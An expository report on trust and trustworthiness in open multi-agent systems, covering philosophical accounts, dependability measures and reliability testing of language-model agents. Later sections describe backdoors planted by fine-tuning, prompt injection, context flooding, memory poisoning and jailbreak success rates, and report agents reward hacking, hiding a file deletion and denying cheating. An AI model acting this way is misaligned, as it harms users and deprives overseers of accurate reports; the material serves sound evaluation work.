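# Trustworthiness and Trust in Open Multi-Agent Systems

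## What trust and trustworthiness mean, and why one does not guarantee the other

A multi-agent system is a group of software agents that interact by trading, negotiating or delegating work. The system is open when its agents have different owners and can enter and leave without a single authority's approval. An agent in an open system will eventually have to depend on an agent it doesn't know. Trustworthiness is a property of the unknown agent, roughly that it can and will do what the first agent needs from it. Trust is the first agent's belief about the unknown agent. The first agent can therefore trust an agent that isn't trustworthy, or fail to trust one that is.

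Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings (2004), in *Trust in multi-agent systems*, point out that each agent in an open system represents a different stakeholder, so its designer will most plausibly build it to serve that stakeholder's interests. Agents can also come and go, so a seller can deliver shoddy goods, leave as soon as the buyer pays, and rejoin under a new identity with a clean record. An agent with perfect information about its partners could still work out its best move. But real agents have limited computing power and limited means of learning about the world, so they rarely have that information and must rely on trust.

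Many of the agents that companies now deploy run on large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) define such an agent as a system that repeatedly plans a step, acts using its tools and observes the result. The model does the planning, a program called the harness turns the model's output into actions, and other software called the scaffold gives the model tools and memory. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by how much governance the agents share. One organisation may govern every agent, or several may deploy agents under agreed rules. In what they call open environments, agents interact over public infrastructure with no central authority.

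Suppose a company's purchasing agent receives a supply contract in a language nobody at the company reads. It searches a public directory and finds a translation agent run by a firm it has never dealt with. The entry advertises accurate legal translation, delivery within the hour and strict confidentiality. The purchasing agent can send the contract, including its prices, or look elsewhere.

### The vocabulary

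The purchasing agent is the trustor, the party that trusts or might trust, and the translation agent is the trustee. Each agent has an operator, the person or organisation that runs it and answers for it. Reliance is depending on another party, whatever one believes about it, so the purchasing agent relies on the translation agent as soon as it sends the file. Trust is the trustor's belief that the trustee, which it does not control, will do what the trustor depends on it to do. A software agent holds such a belief if it carries some estimate of how the other will behave, as a number or a line in its working notes, and acts on it, whether or not this resembles a human conviction.

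An agent is trustworthy to a given party, in a given matter, if it is able and disposed to do what that party depends on it to do. An agent with this disposition can still fail through bad luck. Smart, Hall and Boniface (2022), in *Relativistic conceptions of trustworthiness*, use the example of someone who has agreed to deliver a parcel by eight. Outside forces may prevent the delivery even though the courier was disposed to make it. By the same logic, one successful delivery does not establish that the courier had that disposition.

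Other writers define the terms differently. Ramchurn and colleagues define trust as a belief that the other party will do what it says, or will reciprocate, "given an opportunity to defect to get higher payoffs". That condition matters because an agent with nothing to gain from cheating hardly needs anyone's trust. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (2026) defines trust as a human decision or disposition to rely on a system, and trustworthiness as the properties that justify it. This use of "trust" for both belief and reliance is awkward because either can occur without the other. A company may use a translator it doubts because no other handles the language, or leave unused one it believes in because the job is too small to bother with.

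A system also usually has more than one trustor. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) distinguishes three overlapping kinds of trust: an individual developer's trust in an agent, one agent's trust in another, and an organisation's trust in a whole system. Here the purchasing agent depends on the translation agent, and the company depends on the system's output. If a clause is mistranslated, the purchasing agent may use it in negotiations before any human has looked at it.

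### Buhnova's argument

The claim that trustworthiness does not guarantee trust comes from *Trust Management in the Internet of Everything* (Buhnova, 2022), a tutorial on networks that join people, devices, data and autonomous machines such as cars. Buhnova argues that engineers can make the individual components of such a network more secure, reliable and available, but trust is a belief about a system that is out of our control. A system's declaration that it is trustworthy guarantees nothing, because malicious agents can enter with hidden intentions and announce cooperative goals.

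Trustworthiness does not guarantee trust, but the example of a malicious agent hiding behind a friendly announcement does not quite show this, because that agent is untrustworthy. The example shows that *declared* trustworthiness is weak evidence of actual trustworthiness. Much later in the tutorial, Buhnova makes the relevant point that a trustworthy agent may still go untrusted, especially if others attack its reputation or its peers hold biased opinions.

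The appeal to control does not help much either, because lack of control explains only why the company needs a belief where it would otherwise give an order. How good that belief can be depends on the evidence, and the company can gather evidence without control. It does not control the translation firm's servers and cannot stop the firm from changing its agent tomorrow, but it can still send a clause whose correct translation it already has and check what comes back.

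An unverified declaration proves little because a dishonest agent can make it as easily as an honest one. Verifying a property can be informative, to the extent that a dishonest agent would struggle to pass the check. In Buhnova's example, a drone approaching another asks it for a "digital twin", a software model of the other drone's intended behaviour. The twin is still a declaration and proves nothing by itself, but the first drone can inspect it for malicious actions, compare the other's actual flight against it, and report any deviation to an authority that can lower the offender's reputation.

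Checking a drone's behavior against its declared plan can still mislead in both directions. Buhnova warns that a well-behaved drone may be reported unfairly because it deviated slightly from an inaccurate model. A drone that follows its plan until a critical moment will pass every check before then. Verification supports much stronger conclusions than a promise does, but only about the property checked and under the conditions of the check.

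### Three gaps

Three separate gaps lie between a good translation agent and a buyer's belief in it. Buhnova's slogan covers all three at once, which makes it hard to disagree with but also hard to act on.

One reason trustworthiness does not guarantee trust is that an agent may have a property without producing evidence of it. Suppose the translation agent deletes every document after delivery. The buyer receives exactly what it would have received from an agent that kept copies. A buyer that reads both languages can check the translation for accuracy, but it cannot tell from the translation whether the agent kept the document confidential. Gathering evidence can even damage the property. In a talk on trust, the philosopher Onora O'Neill recalls a midwife who complained that the paperwork, which existed to show that midwives were doing their job, now took longer than delivering the baby.

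The property that somebody measured may also differ from the property that the trustor needs. Anderson's *Security Engineering*, a standard textbook, lists six meanings of "system", ranging from a single component, such as a smartcard, to a whole that includes the applications, staff, management and customers. Vendors and evaluators mostly consider the narrower meanings, but a business has to deal with the widest. Anderson reports many systems that were advertised, or even certified, as secure because their hardware was secure, but that broke badly when someone ran a particular application or used the equipment in a way its designers had not foreseen.

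The translation firm could publish a correct figure for its model's accuracy on news articles, but the buyer depends on more than the model. It also depends on the harness that splits a long contract into pieces, the disk that stores the file, and the employees who can open it. It needs a term defined on page two to keep the same meaning on page forty. More tests on news articles will not help with any of this. Smart and colleagues report a related criticism of the usual practice of defining trustworthy AI by a list of features such as safety, reliability and fairness. These lists do not explain why the features bear on trustworthiness, which makes it hard to tell when an important one is missing.

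The last gap is between evidence and belief, because sound evidence about the right property may still not persuade the trustor. Buhnova gives the example of newcomers. Trust-management schemes that score agents between 0 and 1 usually give a new agent a score between 0 and 0.5. A starting score near 0.5 lets a malicious agent do harm before its score falls, and encourages agents with bad records to leave and return under new names. If the starting score is near 0, a good newcomer may never get a first job, and so never produce the evidence that would raise its score. A trustor can also believe more than the evidence supports, as when a purchasing agent accepts a confidently worded directory entry without checking it.

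A trustor that closes this last gap can still be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* distinguishes trust that is justified, for instance by good evidence, from trust that is well grounded, meaning that the trustee really is trustworthy. A buyer can weigh excellent evidence correctly and still hire a dishonest agent. Trust is calibrated when its strength matches the trustee's actual trustworthiness, so calibration requires all three gaps to be narrow. Better tests help with the first gap, a clearer statement of what the buyer needs helps with the second, and a change in how the trustor weighs what it learns helps with the third.

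### Four combinations

Crossing the belief with the property gives four cases.

| | The agent is trustworthy | The agent is not trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| **The buyer trusts it** | The buyer expects accurate and confidential work, and gets it. | The buyer expects the same, and the operator sells the contract prices to a competitor. |
| **The buyer does not trust it** | A careful new agent has no record, so the buyer passes it over. | The buyer learns that the agent invents clauses, and takes its business elsewhere. |

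The top right cell is misplaced trust. O'Neill's example is Bernard Madoff's investors, who handed over their savings and lost them. Errors of this kind tend to come to light because the loss is visible. The error in the bottom left cell, failing to trust a trustworthy agent, is much harder to detect, since nobody sees the good translation that the agent was never asked to make. A buyer that learns only from its own bad experiences will therefore grow more suspicious over time, and its records will seem to justify the suspicion.

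The bottom row also combines distrust with the mere absence of trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that these differ, since one can neither trust nor distrust someone. The purchasing agent starts in that neutral state because it has no view of the translation agent. Distrusting unknown agents by default is perhaps a sensible policy for expensive contracts, but it isn't based on anything the translation agent has done.

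### "Trusted" in security engineering

Computer security uses "trusted" in a sense that conflicts with the ordinary one. Anderson follows the definition used by the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency: a trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy, and a trustworthy component is one that won't fail. A component is therefore trusted because of its position in the system, whatever anyone thinks of it. Anderson imagines an NSA employee selling key material to a Chinese diplomat. If nobody authorised the sale, the employee is "trusted but not trustworthy".

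Gollmann (2006), in *Why Trust is Bad for Security*, traced how this usage developed. In a 1970s security model, "trusted subjects" were those exempt from the mandatory rules. The US government's 1985 evaluation criteria defined a "trusted computing base" as all the protection mechanisms that together enforce a system's security policy. Gollmann summarised trusted components as "those that can hurt you". Later, programmers began calling code "trusted" when it ran with many privileges. The label describes how much damage a flaw in the code could do, though it is easy to mistake for praise.

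In this sense, the translation agent is trusted as soon as it holds the contract, even if the purchasing agent thinks it is probably a thief. Trust as engineers use the word is therefore closer to reliance than to belief. This definition is useful in practice because the purchasing agent can reduce such trust without forming any view of the translation agent. If it removes the prices from the contract before sending it, a leak would do less harm. Gollmann makes the same point about access rights in joint research projects, where partners see only the files they need. Partners need not take this as an insult, since it is the ordinary need-to-know principle.

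Anderson calls a component trustworthy if it won't fail. In the 1980s usage that Gollmann reports, a trustworthy component also comes with evidence that it won't fail. A sound component without that evidence is therefore trustworthy to Anderson but not to the evaluators of the 1980s. Gollmann advises people to stop using the word "trust" in most of security and say what they mean, but the industry has not followed this advice.

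### What a trustee must be like

Most philosophers of trust would find the definition of trust as a belief about behaviour too thin. They hold that trust is reliance plus some further factor, but disagree about what that factor is. Baier's influential 1986 article *Trust and Antitrust* gives the best-known illustration. Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down or betrayed them. They relied on his habits, but trust would have meant relying on his good will towards them.

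In another of Baier's examples, customers may keep buying from a shop after somebody has poisoned food on its shelves, because they have to eat and they count on new security guards to frighten off the poisoner. They still rely on other people but no longer trust them. On Baier's account, to trust someone is to accept being vulnerable to ill will that they could have but are not expected to have. Critics reply that people trust strangers without presuming any good will, and that a confidence trickster relies on the victim's good will without trusting the victim.

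*Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) takes accounts like Baier's, which base trust on good will, to imply that one can rely on an AI system but not trust it. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) reports the blunter view that talk of trust in artificial agents is a category mistake, and raises the concern that the phrase "trustworthy AI" encourages people to treat programs as persons. The philosopher Karen Jones, in a 1996 passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, restricts trust to things with wills but includes firms and government bodies among them, and allows that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted". On that reading, the translation firm qualifies as a trustee, whether or not its software does.

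Russell Hardin's account, from the 2002 book *Trust and Trustworthiness*, requires less warmth from the trustee. In the passage that InterPARES Trust reproduces, I trust you because you value the continuation of our relationship and so have your own interest in taking my interests into account. Hardin calls this encapsulated interest. The account suits commerce well, since an operator that hopes to translate the company's next hundred contracts has a reason to handle the first one carefully. For artificial trustees, it directs attention to the operator and its expected future business, because it is far from clear that the software has interests of its own. It also explains why open systems are a poor setting for trust, since a seller who can leave and come back under another name has no relationship to protect.

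The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that someone can value a relationship and look after many of the other person's interests without being trustworthy. For example, an employer might treat the women on his staff well only because he likes having them around to daydream about. They would hardly call him trustworthy if they knew why. A similar case could arise in commerce if an operator valued the company's business only because the company's contracts made good training data. The operator would deliver on time, answer queries politely and protect all of the company's interests except confidentiality.

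Katherine Hawley leaves motives out of her account of trust. In her view, trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and that they will do it. Someone who eats the leftovers of a colleague who always brings too much lunch relies on that food, but does not trust the colleague to supply it, because the colleague has made no commitment. A translation agent's terms of service look like the required kind of commitment, but it may not be the agent's own. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) discusses the proposal that a tool's functions impose norms that it can meet or fail to meet, but expresses doubt that a tool can have the kind of commitments or obligations that would ground trustworthiness. It is again safer to attribute such commitments to the operator.

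The notion of trust furthest from Baier's was designed for machines. *Contextual Trust* (2023) describes the "e-trust" of Mariarosaria Taddeo and Giuseppe Primiero, in which one artificial agent assesses another by the ratio of its successful actions to all the actions it has performed towards the same or similar goals. Good will and betrayal play no part. The ratio requires a history, so it is undefined for a translation agent on its first day.

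Paul Faulkner distinguishes predictive trust, which is reliance plus a belief that the other will come through, from affective trust, which adds the expectation that the other ought to come through and will do so for that reason. A purchasing agent needs the predictive kind, and it probably doesn't matter whether anyone could betray it. But as the philosophers' examples show, knowing why an agent behaves well helps us predict when it will stop, and a success ratio leaves that reason out. Shoppers who count on the guards have reason to worry on the guards' day off. A translation agent with a flawless record on restaurant menus might still misuse a confidential document, because the menus contained nothing worth stealing.

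In *What we don't understand about trust*, O'Neill argues that we should aim for more trust in the trustworthy and none in the untrustworthy. Politicians and pollsters tend to say that society simply needs more trust, which O'Neill calls a stupid aim. Her aim requires judging whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. People cannot rebuild others' trust in them, because it is for others to give, but they can be trustworthy and provide usable evidence of it. O'Neill gives the example of a shop that takes back socks with no questions asked. By making itself vulnerable to its customers, the shop gives them good reason to think it means what it says.

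This largely applies to artificial trustees too. A buyer can test a program's competence and reliability without settling whether it has a will. Honesty is harder to test, and much of it will depend on whether the operator describes its agent truthfully. The sock shop example also suggests that a new translation firm with no record could offer terms under which it loses something if the work is bad.

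### Trustworthy to whom, and in what

O'Neill would trust a certain schoolteacher to teach the reception class to read but not to drive the minibus, so a question about whether one trusts teachers needs to specify a task. Baier makes the same point by analysing trust as a three-place relation, in which A trusts B with some valued thing C. C limits what B may do as well as setting B's duties. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has failed as a babysitter, even if the intention was kind. A translation agent that improved the payment terms without saying so would have failed in the same way.

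Most theorists take trustworthiness to be relative to a trustor, or to a trustor and a task. Smart and colleagues set out the worry that this makes trustworthiness seem to depend on the observer's point of view rather than being a property of the thing trusted. Suppose a terrorist trusts a driverless car to drive into a crowd, and the car instead takes the terrorist to the police station. The car seems trustworthy to the pedestrians but untrustworthy to the terrorist. Similarly, a military drone may seem trustworthy to the army it serves but not to the opposing army.

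Trustworthiness can depend on the trustor and the task without being a matter of opinion, so that inference fails. Whether a key fits depends on the lock, but a locksmith can test it. Similarly, once the trustor and the task are specified, whether the car is able and disposed to do the task is a matter of fact, and the terrorist's confidence does not change it. The example does show that trustworthiness is not an intrinsic property, which an evaluator could measure without asking who depends on the car and for what.

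Smart and colleagues propose instead that an agent is trustworthy if it keeps trustors' expectations free of error, either by doing what they expect or by telling them plainly that it will not. The drone makes no promises to the enemy, so it breaks none and can be trustworthy without qualification. This view is partly right, since a translation agent that declines a language it handles badly is better than one that accepts everything, and a buyer would do well to look for such refusals. But the buyer still has to find out whether the agent will do this job for this company, and can rely on the agent's general candour for that only if the agent knows its own limits. Smart and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the relative view, and say that the two can coexist.

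The purchasing agent should use the relative view of trustworthiness. The same translation agent, with the same software and operator, may be trustworthy to a restaurant that wants its menu in English but untrustworthy to a company whose draft prices a competitor would pay to see.

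## Measuring the trustworthiness of components and of the whole system

Once a buyer has said what it needs from an agent, somebody can try to measure whether the agent provides it. Most of the basic measures come from engineers who faced this problem with telephone exchanges and flight computers, long before language models existed. These measures work well for a single component that fails by accident, but much less well when somebody is trying to make the component fail or when many components share a weakness.

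### Dependability

The standard vocabulary comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues that grew out of more than twenty years of committee work. It defines dependability as "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". Because every system fails sometimes, the paper adds that a system still counts as dependable if its failures are no more frequent or severe than is acceptable. What is acceptable, like trustworthiness in general, depends on the user and the job.

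Dependability has five attributes, and security brings in confidentiality as a sixth.

| Attribute | Meaning | For the translation agent |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Readiness for correct service | It accepts the contract when the company sends it. |
| Reliability | Continuity of correct service | It goes on translating correctly to the last page. |
| Safety | No catastrophic consequences | No mistranslation leads the company into a ruinous deal. |
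| Integrity | No improper alterations of the system | Nobody has tampered with its glossary. |
| Maintainability | Ability to undergo repairs and changes | The firm can correct one term without breaking others. |
| Confidentiality | No unauthorised disclosure | The prices don't reach a competitor. |

Security combines confidentiality, integrity and availability, which can conflict. If the translation firm keeps copies of every contract on several servers, it can resume work quickly after a crash, but a thief has more servers to steal them from.

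Avižienis and colleagues also distinguish three things that people often call "bugs". A fault is the cause of a problem, an error is a wrong state inside the system, and a failure is incorrect service that reaches the user. Suppose a programmer wrote the translation agent's harness so that it splits documents every twenty pages and discards the definitions from earlier pieces. This fault stays dormant while customers send only short documents such as menus. When the supply contract arrives, the agent loses the definition of "Delivery Date", which is an error. The error leads to a failure only if a later clause uses the term and the agent therefore delivers a wrong translation.

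For the purchasing agent, that failure is an external fault. The agent may compute the wrong deadline and pass it on to the company's planners, which starts the chain again in the next system. A crash with an error message would have been much less harmful, because the agent could have used another translation service. Since the agent can't read the original, a fluent but wrong translation doesn't alert it to the problem.

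The same paper defines the dependence of system A on system B as the extent to which B's dependability affects A's, and trust as "accepted dependence". A may accept the dependence explicitly in a contract, without thinking about it, or unwillingly because it has no alternative. As in security engineering, trust in this sense is closer to reliance than to belief, so an engineer can assess it from a system's design. The extent to which A lacks the means to tolerate B's failures is a measure of A's trust in B. For example, a purchasing agent that sends every clause to a second translator trusts the first one less, in this sense, than an agent that signs based on the first translation alone.

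### Measures of reliability and availability

Engineers turn reliability into a number by defining R(t) as the probability that a system works without failure from the start until time t. In the simplest case the system has a constant failure rate λ. If it is still working, the chance that it fails in the next short interval dt is λ dt, however long it has already run. R therefore shrinks by the same fraction in every interval, which gives

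R(t) = exp(−λt)

and a mean time to failure of 1/λ. A translation service that fails on average once in 990 hours of operation gets through a day with probability exp(−24/990), or about 0.976. Its chance of lasting the full 990 hours is only 0.37, so nobody should read the mean as a guarantee.

Availability also takes account of repairs. It is the mean time to failure divided by the sum of that time and the mean time to repair. If the service runs for 990 hours on average and then takes 10 hours to repair, its availability is 990/1000, or 0.99. A service that runs for 9.9 hours on average and takes six minutes to restart also has an availability of 0.99, but it has only about a 9% chance of running for a whole day without interruption. The company wouldn't mind this for one-page letters, which it can send again, but it would if every interruption destroyed a long translation in progress.

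Such requirements can be too strict as well as too lax. Avižienis and colleagues describe a planned American air traffic control system whose specification at first allowed three seconds of complete outage per year, an availability of roughly 0.9999999. A new contract in 1994 allowed five minutes. Avižienis and colleagues classify setting an unjustifiably high requirement as a fault, because it raises costs and may cause the project to fail.

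The exponential formula holds only while λ stays constant. Some programs accumulate small problems, such as leaked memory, and fail more often the longer they run. A language-model agent's failure rate can also change suddenly when its operator switches to another model.

For an agent that does separate jobs, failures per job are usually more useful than failures per hour. Suppose a tester gives the translation agent n independent jobs and it fails none of them. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 300 jobs without a failure, the bound is 1%, meaning that an agent with a failure rate above 1% would have had less than a 5% chance of completing all 300 without failing.

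The bound falls slowly, so a tester needs about 3,000 clean jobs to support a claim of one failure in a thousand, and somebody has to check every one. The method becomes impractical for very small failure rates. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the American aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours as a model for AI. Demonstrating this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a catastrophe, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft.

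### Attackers choose the inputs

The 3/n bound requires the test jobs to be a random sample of future jobs. This is often a tolerable approximation for accidental failures, but not for security, because an attacker looks for inputs on which the agent fails.

*Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) lists many places where an agent can be vulnerable. Someone who fine-tunes a model, training it further on chosen examples, can plant a backdoor that stays inactive until a particular trigger appears. An attacker can hide instructions in a document that the agent reads, which is known as prompt injection, or supply so much harmless text that the agent's safety rules drop out of the limited stretch of text it can take into account. Wibowo and Polyzos argue that every capability added to an agent also creates more ways to attack it. For example, if a translation agent remembers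 a customer's preferred terms, an attacker can poison that memory.

Suppose the translation agent has a backdoor that sends a stranger a copy of any document containing a certain phrase. It could translate 3,000 ordinary contracts without a leak. The calculation would correctly give an upper bound of 0.1% on the leak rate for contracts drawn at random, but the agent would still leak the prices of the first customer whose contract includes the phrase.

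Testers can do better by paying people to attack. In a public contest that Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists for November 2026, participants broke the safeguards of the most resistant model, GPT-6.1 Terra, in 0.3% of attempts, and those of the least resistant, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, in 11.4%. These rates are useful for comparing models, but a buyer can't put 0.3% into a formula as a failure rate, because an attacker may try as often as it likes. If each attempt independently had a 0.3% chance of success, a thousand attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from their failures and can copy attacks that have worked for others.

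### What testing, proof and certification reach

*On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) points out that all methods of demonstrating trustworthiness need a specification, a definitive description of what the system should do. Writing one is often the hardest part. For example, the British Highway Code tells a driver who has overtaken to return to the left "as soon as you can" without cutting in. Learners pick up what this means from an instructor, but testing a driverless car requires a rule that a machine can interpret.

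"Accurate legal translation" is at least as vague. The firm could specify it as similarity to a reference translation, but an agent can score well and still omit a "not". Avižienis and colleagues also count it as a failure when a service complies with its written specification but is unacceptable to the user because the specification was wrong.

Testing examines the real system, including parts that nobody thought to describe. However, results on a sample may not hold in future use. Abeywickrama and colleagues mention AI systems for detecting COVID-19 in X-rays that reached high accuracy by relying on irrelevant features of the images. Such a system passes every test in which those features coincide with the disease. The translation agent might likewise do well on contracts from one industry because they all follow the same template.

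Formal verification replaces testing on a sample of inputs with a mathematical proof that covers every input the model allows, including those an attacker would choose. *Trust Modelling and Verification Using Event-B* (Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah, 2023) applies this to trust between agents. In Event-B, designers start with an abstract model and add detail in steps, proving at each step that the new version is consistent with the previous one. The paper's example is a user who wants an autonomous vehicle to deliver groceries. In the finished model, an agent may trust a vehicle with a delivery only if the vehicle can make it, the agent knows the vehicle's abilities, and the vehicle has publicly committed to the job.

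Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah then state properties that must hold at all times, such as that no agent trusts itself with a task and that a trustor always has someone to trust. A software tool called Rodin automatically produces the required proofs for the abstract model, and the proofs fail if a designer leaves out a necessary condition. Such a proof is a much stronger result than a clean test run. But the model assumes that the agents cooperate and know each other's abilities perfectly, and it records commitment as either true or false. In an open system, the purchasing agent would like to find out whether other agents will cooperate, what they can do, and how committed they are.

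Trying to prove that the translation agent's language model is correct would run into a similar problem, because nobody has a formal definition of a correct translation. The firm could more plausibly prove a property of the harness, such as that it deletes every file after delivery. Even that proof would hold only if the operating system and the disk behave as assumed.

In certification, a third party compares evidence from tests or proofs with a fixed standard and issues a verdict. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes such a scheme for agents in finance. Testers run each task repeatedly and record measures including how often the agent succeeds, whether it follows the rules, how many prohibited actions it attempts, and how long it takes to return to safety after an error. They set the minimum acceptable results before the runs so that nobody can lower them after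 seeing the scores. They also keep the measures separate. This seems right for a buyer like the company, since excellent punctuality shouldn't compensate for leaking prices.

A certificate can't justify more trust than the evidence behind it. It also assumes that the operator is still running the certified version and that the customer is using it under roughly the conditions of the test. The first assumption can easily become false for language-model agents, because an operator can change their instructions in a minute. The firm may share the certifier's verdict through a credential, a statement signed by the certifier, but then the buyer has to judge the certifier as well.

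### The same task, five times

Most published scores for AI agents are averages over many tasks, which can hide whether an agent's failures are predictable. For example, two translation agents might each succeed 90% of the time. One handles nine kinds of contract perfectly and always fails on a tenth, while the other fails at random on one job in ten. Once a buyer learns which kind the first agent fails on, it can send those contracts elsewhere. It can't do this with the second agent, because the kind of contract doesn't help predict failure.

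Two measures distinguish these agents. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) uses pass^k, the probability that k runs of the same task all succeed. If the runs are independent, this is the single-run success rate raised to the power k. The random agent therefore passes all five runs of a task with probability 0.9⁵, or 0.59, while the predictable agent passes all five on nine tasks out of ten. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency separately from success. They estimate the success rate p for each task, compute (2p − 1)², and average over the tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The predictable agent scores 1 and the random agent 0.64.

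Rabanser and colleagues applied such measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted each of 165 general research tasks and 26 simulated customer-service tasks five times. The testers turned off random word choice in the models where they could, so most of the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding in the hardware. Consistency was still low throughout, and agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run. Over two years of releases, overall reliability rose moderately on customer service and hardly at all on the research tasks, although accuracy improved much more.

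Most agents coped well when the testers made tools time out or return errors, but many did worse when the testers merely rephrased the instructions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. On average, recent models' stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate than earlier models' was. On the research tasks, however, it was not noticeably better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. A buyer needs that distinction to decide which translations to have checked.

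These are only two sets of tasks, with one harness for each, and the sets contain mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the original 50 customer-service tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. If a faulty answer key marks an agent's correct solution wrong, the agent looks overconfident. Other experiments nevertheless support Rabanser and colleagues' warning about repeated runs. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared repeats of 50 tasks with the recorded results and found that between 18.0% (for GPT-Sol) and 46.0% (for Sonnet) of tasks came out differently. The average score barely changed because recorded successes tended to get worse and recorded failures tended to get better, so the changes cancelled out.

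Luck would produce that pattern, which should make a buyer wary of a single impressive demonstration. The size of the effect is hard to estimate. In a separate set of runs on 87 tasks, which included those 50, only 25.3% of Sonnet's results varied.

Part of the inconsistency comes from ambiguity in the customer's requests. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) tested whether agents called the same tools with the same inputs when a request was repeated. The inputs were 28% less consistent for ambiguous requests than for structured ones, a larger effect than the choice of model. About 60% of the divergence began in the first two steps. The purchasing agent could therefore probably get more consistent results by stating which legal system, variety of English and defined terms it wants. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), which studied agents that operate a computer's screen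 and keyboard, also attributes inconsistency to ambiguous instructions, as well as to randomness during execution and variation in the agent's behaviour.

None of these experiments tested legal translation, where results may well be worse because checking legal work takes a qualified practitioner. Reid and colleagues note that agents work best in software engineering, where a program can check the output and errors show up quickly.

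### Cheating

A test result is also meaningless if the agent cheated to pass. An agent can satisfy the check without doing the task, for example by tampering with the scoring program, which researchers call reward hacking. Gray Swan reports how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, as a share of runs averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for its GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for its Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

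*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8%, and that the seven lowest rates all belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

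Google's models vary so much that the developer's name is a poor substitute for the exact model and version. A buyer should also be careful with the low figures. Faisal reports that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times, and five runs without cheating would leave an upper bound of 45% on the cheating rate for that variant. Pooling many scenarios makes the overall average much more precise, but that average describes Gray Swan's mix of scenarios, which may not resemble a translation firm's work.

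Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all five frontier models it tested on cybersecurity tasks, and that most of them did not admit it when asked. Asking an agent whether it cheated is therefore a weak check. The American standards agency NIST warns that the problem may grow as more capable models find new ways to cheat. If nobody catches a cheat, the tester counts it as a success and computes 3/n as if the run had been clean.

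### From components to systems

A system can be much less reliable than its components, even when every component has passed its tests. A contract might go through ten components between the supplier's file and the purchasing agent's decision, including a file converter, a program that splits the text, the language model and a glossary. If each works 99% of the time, their failures are independent, and all ten must work, the whole system succeeds with a probability of 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. With a hundred such components, the probability would be about 0.37.

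Redundancy can make a system more reliable than its components. The purchasing agent could ask three translation agents whether a clause allows the supplier to raise its prices, and accept the majority's answer. If each agent is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, exactly two are wrong with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.027, and all three with probability 0.001, so the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But if the agents always fail together, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, as a single agent would be, and the company gains no accuracy by paying for the other two.

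When components tend to fail together, the chain becomes more reliable and the vote less reliable, because the failures are concentrated on fewer occasions. If all ten components in the chain failed on the same occasions, the chain would succeed 99% of the time instead of 90%. An engineer therefore can't tell how often the whole system will fail just from how often each component fails.

Real cases lie between these extremes. Suppose each of the three translation agents is still wrong on 10% of questions, but this includes 5% on which a shared cause misleads all three, and their remaining errors are independent. The majority is then wrong on about 5.8% of questions, roughly twice the figure for independent voters. Adding voters helps very little, because even a hundred would all be wrong on the 5% of questions affected by the shared cause.

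Avižienis and colleagues call such coinciding breakdowns common-mode failures. They distinguish faults that appear only under rare and complicated conditions from "solid" faults, which the same input triggers every time. Running identical copies of a system can overcome the rare kind, since the copies are unlikely to fail at the same moment. Overcoming solid design faults requires versions that different people have designed separately. Running one translation agent three times may therefore help if its mistakes are random, but it won't help if the model has learned the wrong meaning of a term.

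### Shared models

Language models make many of the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* gives an example from a field close to the company's problem.

In this 2026 benchmark, 15 models answered multiple-choice questions. When several of them got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but voting doesn't identify which model that is. A buyer would also need a set of questions with known answers to find out which model is best.

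The same thing happens when models judge other models' work. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine did not meaningfully outperform its best member. Cleverer ways of weighting the votes, even those with access to the correct answers, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's performance and what independent judges would have achieved.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that hiring only the best agents makes their errors more likely to coincide. Errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models, and among models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. Some of the correlation among accurate models may be because they get only the hard or misleading questions wrong, but shared errors harm the buyer whatever their cause.

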